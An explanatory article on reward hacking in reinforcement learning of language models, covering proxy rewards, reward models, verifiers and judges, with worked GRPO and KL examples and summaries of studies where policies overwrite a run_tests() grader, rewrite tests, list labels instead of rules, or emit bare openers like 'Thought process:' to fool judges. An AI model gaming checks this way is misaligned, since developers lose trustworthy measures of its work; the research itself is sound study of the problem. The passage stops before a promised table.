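# Suppressing reward hacking when proxy scores are spuriously high in reinforcement learning of language models

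## What is a proxy reward, and when is its score spuriously high?

Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it act, scoring the result and making high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers of language models apply it late in training, once the model has learned to write from a large body of text and to answer questions from examples. A developer may want an answer to be true, to be useful to the person who asked, or to contain code that works on every input, but no program can measure these things directly for each answer that a training run produces. Training therefore uses a substitute score, called the proxy reward, in place of the true reward, which is what the developer actually wants. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that leave the true reward unchanged or lower it.

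### How a score changes a model

The policy is the language model being trained, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the training loop. The policy samples answers to prompts from a dataset, the proxy scores each answer, an optimiser adjusts the model's parameters, and the adjusted policy samples again. Each answer's contribution to the adjustment is the direction in parameter space that makes the answer more probable, multiplied by a number for how good the answer was. That number is positive if the policy should produce more answers like it and negative if it should produce fewer. Because the number comes from the proxy alone, an overrated answer gets the same weight as a good answer with the same score.

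Two families of training differ in where the score comes from. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a separate network learns to predict their choices, and the policy then trains against that network. Lambert traces this loop to 2017 work that trained agents from human comparisons, and its first use on language models to 2019. OpenAI's later InstructGPT, whose recipe he calls the foundation of modern RLHF, used about 33,000 prompts to train the scoring network and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning itself. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned scorer with a program that compares the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or runs the submitted code against tests. Tülu 3, an openly documented model, used RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts to improve core skills, and DeepSeek-R1 then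 made it the main stage of training for a reasoning model. DeepSeek-R1's last stage mixed verifiable rewards with learned preference scores, so one policy can be trained against several proxies, each with its own errors.

### Reward models, verifiers and model judges

The usual proxy in RLHF is a reward model, a language model altered to output a single number r for a prompt and an answer. It learns from comparisons by way of the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference in scores into a probability that a judge prefers answer a to answer b:

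P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% probability of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the higher-scoring answer's probability to about 73%, and a lead of two raises it to about 88%. Training adjusts the network until the answers that people chose get high probabilities. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every score would change nothing, and a single score has no meaning on its own. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) point out in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the pairs come from the initial model. The data therefore determine the scores only for the kind of answer that this model tended to write.

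A verifier is a fixed check that accepts or rejects a response, usually with a reward of 1 or 0. In mathematics, it must find the final answer before comparing it with the solution, so developers often require a set format and add a format reward to the correctness reward. Verifiers are mostly exact on the narrow thing they check, but they can accept faulty responses. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) gives the standard example of code that passes the available tests but fails on inputs the tests omit. Checking only the final answer also leaves the reasoning before it unassessed.

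A model judge is a language model given a prompt that contains the grading criteria, the question, the answer and, where one exists, the correct solution. It suits tasks for which nobody can write a grading rule, such as proofs, or answers with many equivalent forms. Lambert reproduces a widely used prompt that tells the judge to ignore the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, because judges are prone to bias from each of these. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) adds that a judge replaces human preference with another model's approximation of it, so that model's blind spots become part of the policy's target.

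### Hackable proxies and spuriously high scores

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking. A proxy and a true reward are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise the expected proxy reward while lowering the expected true reward. The paper's example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, all equally worth cleaning. If the proxy rewards cleaning only the attic, then cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy reward than cleaning the bedroom and the kitchen (1 versus 0) but a lower true reward (1 versus 2), so the pair is hackable. If the proxy rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom, no such reversal exists, even though the proxy still omits the kitchen.

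Skalse and colleagues prove that when policies can choose randomly between actions, as language models do, a pair of rewards can be unhackable only if one of them is constant. Practically every proxy in use is therefore hackable in this sense. This means that, among all possible policies, there are two where switching from one to the other raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. It doesn't establish whether training will lead to such a switch.

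*Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, such as typical human driving in a traffic simulator. A policy is hacking if optimising the proxy leaves it with less true reward than the base policy. This definition and the one from Skalse and colleagues can disagree about the same run. Suppose the proxy climbs throughout training while the true reward goes from 0.5 to 0.8 and back to 0.6. The proxy ranks the final policy above the peak one and the true reward ranks it below, which is the reversal that Skalse and colleagues describe. But the final model is still better than the starting model, so it isn't hacking under the second definition if the starting model is the base policy. A claim that a method "prevents reward hacking" is therefore ambiguous unless it specifies the definition.

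Both definitions concern policies, whereas a spuriously high score is a property of one answer, which the proxy rates above what its real quality warrants. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) calls a verifier optimistic when its scores exceed the true reward on average. An excess that is the same for every answer is harmless, because training responds to differences between scores. The excess does harm when it lets a worse answer match or outscore a better one. The paper measures this with a selection error, the probability that the proxy prefers the worse of two texts, with ties counted as half. In the paper's task, a model must give a decision and the reasons for it. A verifier that checks only the decision has a selection error of 0.504, so it judges the reasons about as well as chance.

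Even an unbiased scorer can produce spuriously high scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) works through the simplest case, in which the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both the true reward and the noise are normally distributed. Selecting answers with high proxy scores then partly selects for high noise. If the noise and the true reward have equal variance, on average half of the amount by which a proxy score exceeds the mean is spurious. A higher proxy score still implies a somewhat higher expected true reward, so this kind of noise cannot explain runs in which the true reward falls.

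### One group of eight answers

DeepSeek introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which is now common in RLVR. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, and each answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. The update then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

In this example, a model samples eight programs for one coding prompt. Two are correct, one is a hack that passes the tests without solving the task, and five fail. The proxy rewards add up to 3, so their average is 3/8, or 0.375. The last column of the table gives the advantages under the true reward, whose average is 2/8.

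| Answers | Number | Proxy reward | Advantage | Advantage under the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 2 | 1 | +0.625 | +0.75 |
| Hack | 1 | 1 | +0.625 | −0.25 |
| Rejected | 5 | 0 | −0.375 | −0.25 |

The hack and the correct programs get the same advantage, so the update does not distinguish between them. The hack also lowers the correct programs' advantage by raising the group average. Subtracting only the average, as here, is a variant of GRPO called Dr. GRPO. The original algorithm also divides by the group's standard deviation, here about 0.48, which changes the advantages to roughly +1.29 and −0.77, but the hack and the correct programs still get the same advantage.

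Hacking needs two measures, which differ in this group. The hack rate is the share of all sampled answers that are hacks, here one in eight. The hacked share is the share of rewarded answers that are hacks, here one in three. The hack rate equals the hacked share times the acceptance rate, here 1/3 × 3/8 = 1/8.

The hack rate and the hacked share can move in opposite directions. If the policy later writes five correct programs, two hacks and one failure, the hacked share has dropped from 33% to 29% while the hack rate has doubled to 25%. A damaged policy that produces one hack in twenty answers and nothing correct has a hack rate of only 5% but a hacked share of 100%. A low hack rate by itself may only mean that the policy has stopped learning, so Moya and colleagues require that the probability of hacks fall without a fall in the probability of correct answers.

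### The penalty for moving away

Most RLHF, and some RLVR, does not maximise the proxy alone. It adds a cost for drifting from a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the policy from the start of the run. The measure of drift is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence: the average, over the policy's own answers, of the logarithm of how much more probable the policy makes each answer than the reference model does. With x for the prompt, y for the answer and π for the policy, training maximises

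E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The number β is the price of drift. If the policy could set the probability of every answer freely, the best it could do has an exact form:

π_opt(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Here Z(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving this equation for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π_opt). The first term does not depend on the policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π_opt, so π_opt maximizes the objective.

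The optimal policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward. A large β keeps these factors close to one, so the policy stays close to the reference model. With a small β, slight differences in score produce large differences in probability. A one-point lead over another response multiplies a response's relative odds by 2.7 at β = 1 and by about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

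Suppose the reference model's probabilities match the eight programs, with 0.25 correct, 0.125 hacks and 0.625 rejected. At β = 0.5, every accepted program gains a factor of about 7.4 over the rejected ones, so after rescaling the optimum has 0.54 correct, 0.27 hacks and 0.18 rejected. The hack rate has more than doubled, but hacks are still exactly one third of accepted programs, because hacks and correct answers earned the same reward and so grew by the same factor. A larger β would have made both grow less. A reward model is more dangerous here because it can score a hack above every correct answer, and then the hacked share of accepted programs grows too. Real networks cannot set each answer's probability separately and seldom reach the optimum, so actual runs depart from these figures. Gao and colleagues found in their experiments that the penalty did no more for the true score than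 stopping early.

### How researchers know that a score was spurious

Moya and colleagues prove that the prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients in a training log have the same statistical distribution whether every accepted answer is correct or some are hacks. Detecting hacking therefore requires a second source of truth that the policy does not train on.

For RLHF, the most common source of the true reward is a gold reward model. Human labels are too expensive to collect at every stage of a run, so Gao and colleagues replaced the humans with a reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers by marking the one it scored higher, and they used these labels to train smaller proxies of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. When they optimised a policy against a proxy, the gold model's score for the results rose at first and later fell. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward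 optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used the same setup with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. Both studies treat the gold model's score as the true reward. The method therefore measures errors that arise between the labels and the proxy but not any gap between the labels and what people really want, so it probably understates hacking in practice.

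Ground-truth tests avoid this difficulty where the task permits them. Arunkumar and colleagues had a model explain why an access-control rule allowed or blocked a request. The rules cover only 124,416 possible situations, so a program can compute exactly which features of a request decided the outcome and score every explanation precisely. They trained a model with 4 billion parameters against a proxy that checks whether the cited features suffice for the decision but does not penalize superfluous ones. After 150 steps, the proxy score was 0.940, while the true reward on unseen rules had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. Training from the same start on the exact reward raised the true reward to 0.871 on average. Few experiments show a spurious score this clearly, but the task is much narrower than those that developers care about. Math problems with known answers allow a similar check on model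 judges. Ackermann and colleagues trained a small model on school math problems using a judge that was given the correct answer, and the true reward still collapsed.

Neither method is available for open-ended writing, so researchers use an independent judge, typically a stronger model that compares the trained policy's answers with a baseline's. Ackermann and colleagues evaluate their RLHF runs this way, using the win rate under a GPT model. This is the weakest of these checks, because a judge exposes a spurious score only where its own errors differ from the proxy's. If both give higher ratings to long and confident answers, a policy that has learned to write them will score better on both.

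## How does a bad answer come to earn a high score?

Each kind of proxy has its own way of overrating bad answers. In a reward model the trouble starts with the data, because the comparisons record which answer a person chose but not the reason for the choice. Suppose that in every pair the chosen answer is correct and long, while the other is wrong and short, and that the network computes its score as

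r = a · correct + b · long

where "correct" and "long" equal 1 for an answer with that property and 0 otherwise. The two answers in each pair then differ by a + b, and the Bradley-Terry formula uses nothing but this difference. A network with a = 2 and b = 0 therefore fits the data exactly as well as one with a = 0.5 and b = 1.5. The first network scores correctness. The second gives a long wrong answer one point more than a short correct one.

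Real datasets contain some pairs in which a short correct answer beat a long wrong one, and these pairs lower b, but a small dataset may have very few of them for a given kind of question. The resulting error does little harm while the policy writes answers like those in the data, where length and correctness go together, but it starts to matter once training produces long wrong answers. More comparisons can fix this error unless the people who made the choices favoured length for its own sake. In that case, the reward model predicts the labels correctly, but the labels don't accurately reflect quality.

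### Cues that mislead reward models

Length is the most familiar of these cues, but there are others. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *HARVE*, looked for them by building 1,203 pairs of answers, each with one good answer and one deliberately flawed one. For the 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two attorneys drafted or revised the questions and good answers, and a language model rewrote each good answer to introduce the flaw while keeping its length and structure. The flawed versions average 1.01 times as many words as the originals, so length cannot explain why a reward model would score them higher.

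The team tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. Depending on the model, the good answer outscored the flawed one in an average of 68% to 84% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Some models did much worse on particular flaws. When the flawed answer was professional advice stripped of appropriate caveats, one model with 3 billion parameters scored the good answer higher in only 21% of pairs, so removing the caveats usually raised an answer's score. Another model of the same size got 76% of these pairs right. On one of two kinds of broken reasoning, six of the eight models made no errors, but on the other kind none got more than 79% right. The largest model had a lower average than one with 3 billion parameters.

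A language model wrote these flaws on request, so the benchmark shows that the errors exist but not how easily a policy would find them. *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, describes an experiment that trained a policy against a process reward model, a learned scorer that grades each step of the reasoning. When the experimenters rephrased the trained policy's answers, 43% of the gain in reward disappeared, so much of the gain depended on wording.

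### Empty answers that satisfy a judge

Even when a model judge is given the correct answer, it can accept a response that contains no answer. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found this when one of their training runs collapsed. The policy's responses had shrunk to fewer than 30 tokens (words or pieces of words) and consisted of phrases that normally open a solution, such as "Solution" or "Thought process:", with no solution after them. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, kept rewarding them. According to Gupta and Joshi, 94% of outputs had turned into "Thought Process:".

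Zhao and colleagues then gave a range of judges ten such responses on five sets of reasoning questions. Four of the responses were a blank space or a punctuation mark, and six were openers, including the words for "solution" in Chinese, Japanese and Spanish. None of the ten answers anything, so every acceptance is an error. The table covers a set of mixed factual and commonsense questions and gives the percentage on which a judge accepted the response.

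| Judge | A single colon | "Thought process:" | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 77.2 | 73.0 | 66.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 64.4 | 73.8 | 55.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 49.2 | 67.0 | 51.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7 | 11.7 | 9.0 |
| GPT-4o | 4.7 | 28.9 | 10.4 |
| o1 | 0.4 | 3.4 | 0.9 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |

The 72-billion-parameter Qwen model accepted empty responses more than five times as often as the 7-billion-parameter version, so a larger judge is not necessarily safer. Prompting the judge to reason before its verdict, or taking a majority vote over several verdicts, did not reliably help. Removing the question from the judge's prompt helped a good deal, which suggests that the question contributed to the false acceptances.

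All these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and the low rates for the last two in the table suggest that current models would seldom accept a bare colon. But a fixed list of ten phrases is a mild test. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers searched a judge's own likely outputs for tokens that trigger acceptance, and found some that worked more than 90% of the time on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. The survey treats this as an upper bound, because more realistic attacks that append a token succeeded 27.5% to 58% of the time on judges built on Llama and at most 23% of the time on those built on Qwen and Gemma. Retraining a judge on known triggers stops it from accepting those, but not necessarily others. After one judge was retrained this way, a new search still found tokens that it accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

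### Verifiers that check too little

Phrasing doesn't sway a program in this way, but a program checks only what its author wrote into it. What it checks affects whether it tends to accept wrong answers or reject right ones. Programs that compare a final answer with the known solution mostly err by rejecting correct answers. Gupta and Joshi report that on mathematics, at least 99% of the answers these programs accept are right, but they reject 7% to 14% of the correct ones, often because of differences in notation.

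Test suites for code tend to err the other way, by accepting incorrect programs. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes verifiers that run only the tests a model can see, or that treat printed output as evidence that a program is correct. Ordinary test suites also have gaps. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined the tests of MBPP, a collection of short Python problems. By the survey's account, the original tests accepted 15.3% of an untrained model's programs that a longer suite rejected, although inspection showed that only about half of these were wrong. Deliberate searching finds more gaps. On 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, an automated attacker that kept revising its attempts found a patch that passed the tests but was known to be incorrect.

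The definition of success can also have a gap, as *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates. In its tasks, a model receives descriptions of trains and their cars, with each train labeled eastbound or westbound, and must give a logical rule that explains the labels, for example that a train is eastbound if it carries a red car. Many differently worded rules can be correct, so the verifier applies the output to the given trains and checks whether every label comes out right, rather than comparing the output with a model solution. An output that just lists the labels ("train 0 is eastbound, train 1 is eastbound" and so on) passes this check without containing any rule. Some outputs disguised the list as a rule by defining an eastbound train as one that has car 0_1, or car 1_1, or another individually named car.

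To catch these outputs, the researchers renamed all the trains and cars, left their colours and other attributes unchanged, and applied the same output again. A real rule still works after the renaming, but a list fails because its names no longer exist. An output that passes the first check and fails the second counts as a shortcut.

GPT-5 nano took the shortcut on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks (74%) and found a real rule on only 3%. GPT-5 mini at its highest reasoning effort took the shortcut on 59 of the same 250 tasks. At low effort, it took no shortcuts on the benchmark's 1,000 tasks, but it also solved far fewer of the hard ones. The full GPT-5 took four shortcuts in total.

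The paper's abstract describes the behaviour as specific to models trained by RLVR and absent from others. None of the models without RLVR training took a shortcut, but neither did two of the three Olmo models, which had it. The third, Olmo 3.1, had a longer training run than the Olmo 3 model of the same size and took 13 shortcuts. The researchers had to assume how OpenAI had trained its models.

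A controlled experiment gives firmer evidence on the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model for about 500 steps. One copy received its reward from the original check and the other from the check with renamed objects. For the first copy, scores on both checks rose together until about step 250. Then the score on the original check kept rising while the other levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a scale of 10. For the second copy, the gap stayed near zero. The experiment covers one model and one kind of puzzle, but the two runs differed only in the check used for reward, so the flaw in the original check is the likely source of the shortcuts.

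### A grader that the answer can overwrite

In the train puzzles, the verifier works as written, but the policy gives it output that the verifier's author didn't foresee. In other cases, the policy can change the verifier. *Steering RL Training* (ariaw, Engels and Nanda, 2025) presents a small, openly available environment built around this flaw for testing interventions against hacking.

The tasks are medium and hard programming problems from LeetCode, a site for practising coding interviews. A function called run_tests() holds the test cases and raises an error if one fails. The environment defines this function before it executes the model's code. If that code defines its own run_tests(), the new definition replaces the original, and the grader calls the replacement. The authors consider this close to mistakes researchers could make when building coding environments. The prompt does not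 mention the loophole, only that a function called run_tests() will evaluate the solution.

Each answer is classified by whether its code passes the full set of LeetCode tests, whether it defines run_tests(), and whether it passes its own version of that function. An answer is a hack if it passes its own version but fails the real tests. If it defines the function but also solves the problem, it counts as a correct answer with an attempted hack. Because the environment includes the real tests, the hack rate can be measured exactly.

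The policy was Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model. Before training, it hacked or attempted to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Training used GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 answers to each prompt, and the model found the loophole in every observed run after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked on about 79% of evaluation problems and overwrote the function while giving a correct answer on another 14%. The evaluation used ten other names for the function, so the models had learned more than a fixed string. Some of the replacement functions returned immediately without testing anything. Others printed the results instead of checking them, or contained wrong test cases that matched the model's own wrong output.

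The model's behaviour before training is evidence that it did not just read the sentence in the prompt as a request to write tests. So is the result from a comparison model, which trained on the same problems without the loophole and hacked in about 0% of answers. However, with a prompt that explained that the function checks test cases and raises an error if any fails, the hack rate after training was about 21%, down from 79%. Ambiguity may therefore have made the loophole easier to learn, though the 21% figure comes from a single run.

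### Rubrics: credit for the wrong thing, and criteria that nobody wrote

For open-ended questions, developers often give a model judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for one prompt. The judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. An answer that meets criteria worth 6 of 10 points scores 0.6. A bad answer can score high if the judge credits a criterion that the answer doesn't meet. It can also score high if the judge applies every criterion correctly but the rubric omits something important.

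Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, using either GPT-4o-mini as a weak training verifier or GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one. A panel of three stronger judges from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics but had no influence on training, so any gap between the verifier's score and the panel's must come from how each applied the criteria.

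Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria on which the policy had started earning credit. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of this new credit that all three panel judges reject. If the new credit is worth 20 points and all three judges reject 8 of them, the rate is 40%. Credit stands if even one judge accepts it, so the rate probably understates exploitation.

Under the weak verifier, the exploitation rate rose during training from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training reward kept rising, while the panel's score rose much less and then levelled off. Under the strong verifier, the exploitation rate stayed between 15% and 28% with no upward trend. Testing the weak verifier on the starting model's answers would have made its errors seem less serious, since wrong acceptances made up only 10% of its medical verdicts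 on those answers. The two measures have different denominators, but the errors were far more concentrated in new credit, which is where training changes the policy.

The 53,447 wrong credits followed a few patterns. In a third of them, the criterion required two things and the verifier gave credit when the answer met only one. In a fifth, the answer was on the right topic but didn't make the required claim. The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the types of error occurred in nearly the same proportions. Quality also suffered on HealthBench, a separate set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. The policy trained under the weak verifier peaked there at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the one trained under the strong verifier was still improving at the end.

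The second fault remained even with a better verifier. For the medical policy trained under the strong verifier, the panel judges preferred the trained model's answer on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the starting model's on 78.4% when they compared answers without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 0.85 for factual correctness and 2.91 for conciseness.

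Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the high scores to what rubrics contain. It is much easier to list the facts and warnings an answer should include than every way it could mislead or ramble. In a sample of 500 prompts, criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that check for errors or forbid something carried only 8.6%. During training, the share of the first kind that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of the second kind fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Answers grew much longer and contained more false claims. The researchers acknowledge that these are correlations and that they trained only one model in each configuration. The judges that compared answers without a rubric are also language models with their own biases. Such judges often favour longer answers, but here they preferred the shorter ones, so that bias can't explain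 the result.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately added an error to the reward. Their training reward is an ordinary judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detects a chosen feature. The feature was certain words, a blessing, self-praise, or a certain layout. They tested each feature on two datasets with Qwen3-4B as the policy. They recorded the two parts of the reward separately, so they could identify when the policy began to increase its bonus at the expense of the task.

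The policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings, starting between step 68 and step 478. It never exploited blessings in an instruction-following dataset or layout in medical conversations, presumably because it almost never produced those features there by chance. Among the six, hacking began sooner where the feature had tended to occur in successful answers during the first 60 steps. In the instruction-following data, the odds that a successful answer contained self-praise were about half those for an unsuccessful one, and hacking began at step 478. The chosen words were slightly more common in successful answers, and hacking began at step 116. Six settings are few for a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because training for the task would make a feature that accompanies good answers more frequent even before the bonus does.

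A planted bonus shows much more clearly when hacking begins than do the flaws that Mahmoud and colleagues found in existing judges, but it is less realistic. It also imitates only the first fault, a judge that gives credit the rubric doesn't justify. Because the design uses the ordinary judge's score as the standard of quality, it can't reveal anything the rubric leaves out.

### Random and systematic errors

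Two verifiers with the same error rate can be very different targets for a policy. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, call an error random if its probability depends only on whether the answer is correct, and not on the prompt or on anything else about the answer. A verifier that computes the right verdict and then sometimes flips it by chance makes errors of this kind. With ρ₊ for the probability of accepting a wrong answer and ρ₋ for the probability of rejecting a correct one, the average rewards are

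correct answer: 1 − ρ₋  wrong answer: ρ₊

and the difference between them is 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋. If the verifier accepts 10% of wrong answers and rejects 20% of correct ones, a correct answer earns 0.8 on average and a wrong one 0.1. The advantage of being correct has shrunk from 1 to 0.7 but still points the right way, and would reverse only if the two error rates added up to more than one. Every wrong answer also has the same expected reward, so the policy has no reason to favour one kind of wrong answer over another.

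A systematic error depends on some property of the prompt or the answer. Egashira and colleagues gave a model sums of decimal numbers and altered an exact verifier to accept any answer containing a certain word, such as "Certainly" or "python", even if the sum was wrong. In another version, the verifier rejected correct answers written in English. Such a verifier's error rate isn't fixed, because the policy can learn to produce or avoid the property. Gupta and Joshi note that a policy trained with the verifier that rejected English began answering in Chinese.

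An average error rate measured before training can therefore be misleading. In the LeetCode environment, fewer than one answer in a thousand tried to overwrite run_tests() at the start, so testing the grader on those answers would have found almost no errors from this source. A verifier that randomly accepts 10% of wrong answers would have a much higher error rate on such a test, but the policy can't learn to exploit random errors.

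The policy can't exploit some systematic errors either. If the answer key has a wrong solution to one problem, the verifier will reward that wrong answer every time, but the policy can't use it on other problems. Gupta and Joshi call a false acceptance exploitable only if the policy can produce whatever triggers it often enough for training to reinforce it. Exploitability therefore depends on both the verifier and the policy, so a flaw that is harmless with a weak model may become exploitable when a developer trains a more capable one against the same verifier.

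## When does training amplify such errors, and when does it leave them alone?

A verifier that accepts some wrong answers creates an opportunity for hacking, but the effect of training with such a verifier varies across published experiments. In some, the errors barely reduce the trained policy's performance, or hacks make up the same share of rewarded answers as they did at the start. In others, a policy that almost never hacked at first ends up hacking on nearly every problem.

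### Experiments in which errors did little harm

In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, and deliberately corrupted the test results. In their main experiment, they reversed every pass and failure in a fixed percentage of answer groups, chosen at random. They then scored the trained models with the uncorrupted tests. Training on clean results gave an average score of 0.890. The score stayed within one point of that with up to 20% of groups reversed, was two points lower at 30%, and dropped substantially at 40%. The 95% interval at 20% runs from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than one point.

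Reversing the results of whole groups at a low rate shrinks the average update but doesn't change its direction. Each reversal turns every advantage A in the group into −A, so with probability p of reversal, the average update is (1 − p)A − pA = (1 − 2p)A. At p = 0.2, the update keeps 60% of its size. Reversing the results of individual answers did more harm. At a rate of 10%, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole groups and 0.900 without noise, though some of these figures come from only two runs. In other runs, a language model that predicted whether the code would pass replaced the tests. The best score was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter judge and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one, from one run each. The judges differed in both the frequency and the kind of errors they made, so these runs can't isolate the effect of systematic errors.

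In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) offer a theory of why noise is often tolerable. It depends on J, the average reward for a correct answer minus that for a wrong one (1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋ above). In their model of GRPO, wrong answers die out if J is positive and take over if it is negative. Noise that leaves J positive only slows training, so J = 0.5 requires roughly twice as many steps as a perfect verifier. When they trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on Python problems with artificial noise, its accuracy on new problems rose for positive J and fell for negative J, as predicted.

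This theory is less reassuring when the verifier always accepts one particular wrong answer, because J then depends on the policy. Suppose that 60% of a policy's answers are wrong, and that the verifier accepts every correct answer but only one wrong answer, which the policy gives 3% of the time. The verifier then accepts 5% of the policy's wrong answers, so J is 0.95. If training eliminates every other wrong answer, the verifier accepts all the wrong answers that remain, and J falls to zero. Rad and colleagues acknowledge that the error rates can change during training, in which case J gives only the current direction. Plesner and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem because they drew the noise afresh each time, so no wrong answer was consistently rewarded.

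*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports errors that persisted but that training did not amplify. It trained a 1.5-billion-parameter coding model on the same 250 MBPP tasks in two sets of five runs, each lasting 400 steps with no KL penalty. One set was rewarded with the original tests and the other with a stronger suite of about a hundred generated tests per task. On new tasks, the models trained with the stronger suite did only 0.20 points better, with an upper bound of 0.75 points on the difference. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the share of falsely accepted programs was at its long-run level within the first few steps and didn't grow. The untrained model already wrote programs with the same wrong outputs.

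An examination of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed the stronger tests confirmed that 48% were wrong, so training did reward real bugs. Two other small models gave similar results, with the share of false acceptances staying flat in one and falling in the other. Training for twice as many steps did not increase the share either. This is good evidence that ordinary gaps in a test suite can be harmless for models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, though larger models might learn to find such gaps.

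### Experiments in which hacking took over

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) builds an environment around a number game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The policy receives one file with the puzzle and another with the test, and can edit both, so it can earn the reward by solving the puzzle, changing the target to a number it can reach, or rewriting the test so that it always passes. A separate check against the original puzzle gives the true reward exactly.

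Of eight models that went straight into reinforcement learning, only two learned to hack. The other six improved at the game. The researchers then fine-tuned these six on 15,599 solutions written by OpenAI's o4-mini, keeping every solution that passed the test. About 1.2% of the solutions (fewer than 200) were hacks. The fine-tuned models still hacked at a rate near zero, but the most susceptible ones began hacking within about 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B finished with hack rates above 96%, and their true reward collapsed. When the researchers removed the hacks from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, hacking stayed near zero and the true reward reached about 0.78. The few hacks in the data therefore caused the later hacking in that model.

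They didn't affect every model in this way. Llama 3.1 8B's hack rate stayed near zero throughout, and those of two smaller models stayed below 20%. To test whether such models had seen too few examples, Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three 3-billion-parameter models on sets of 2,000 solutions with different proportions of hacks. All three models started hacking earlier when the proportion was higher. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at a hack rate of about 19% when 5% of the examples were hacks, and at around 50% when 10% or 20% were. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) reused the environment with demonstrations of which 10% were hacks, and the policy again quickly learned the exploit during RLVR on the proxy.

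Egashira and colleagues' experiments with decimal sums also suggest that errors can do harm. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports that systematic false acceptances in these experiments led to outcomes ranging from a plateau below the best achievable performance to collapse, while random false acceptances did not. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors, not their overall rate.

### The filter result

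The optimal policy under a KL penalty provides a neutral case to compare these findings with. A yes/no verifier gives every accepted answer the same reward, r = 1. For a hack h and a correct answer c to the same prompt, the formula for that policy gives

π_opt(h) / π_opt(c) = [π_ref(h) · exp(1/β)] / [π_ref(c) · exp(1/β)] = π_ref(h) / π_ref(c)

The exponential factors and the rescaling constant cancel, so the odds between the two answers keep their starting value for every β. *Wrong the Same Way* (Li, Pandey and Chen, 2026) describes such training as a filter, because it moves probability from rejected to accepted answers but keeps the accepted answers in the same proportions to one another.

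Suppose a reference model gives a correct answer with probability 0.20, a hack with probability 0.01 and a rejected answer otherwise, so the odds of a hack against a correct answer are 1 to 20. The table shows the optimal policy for three values of β.

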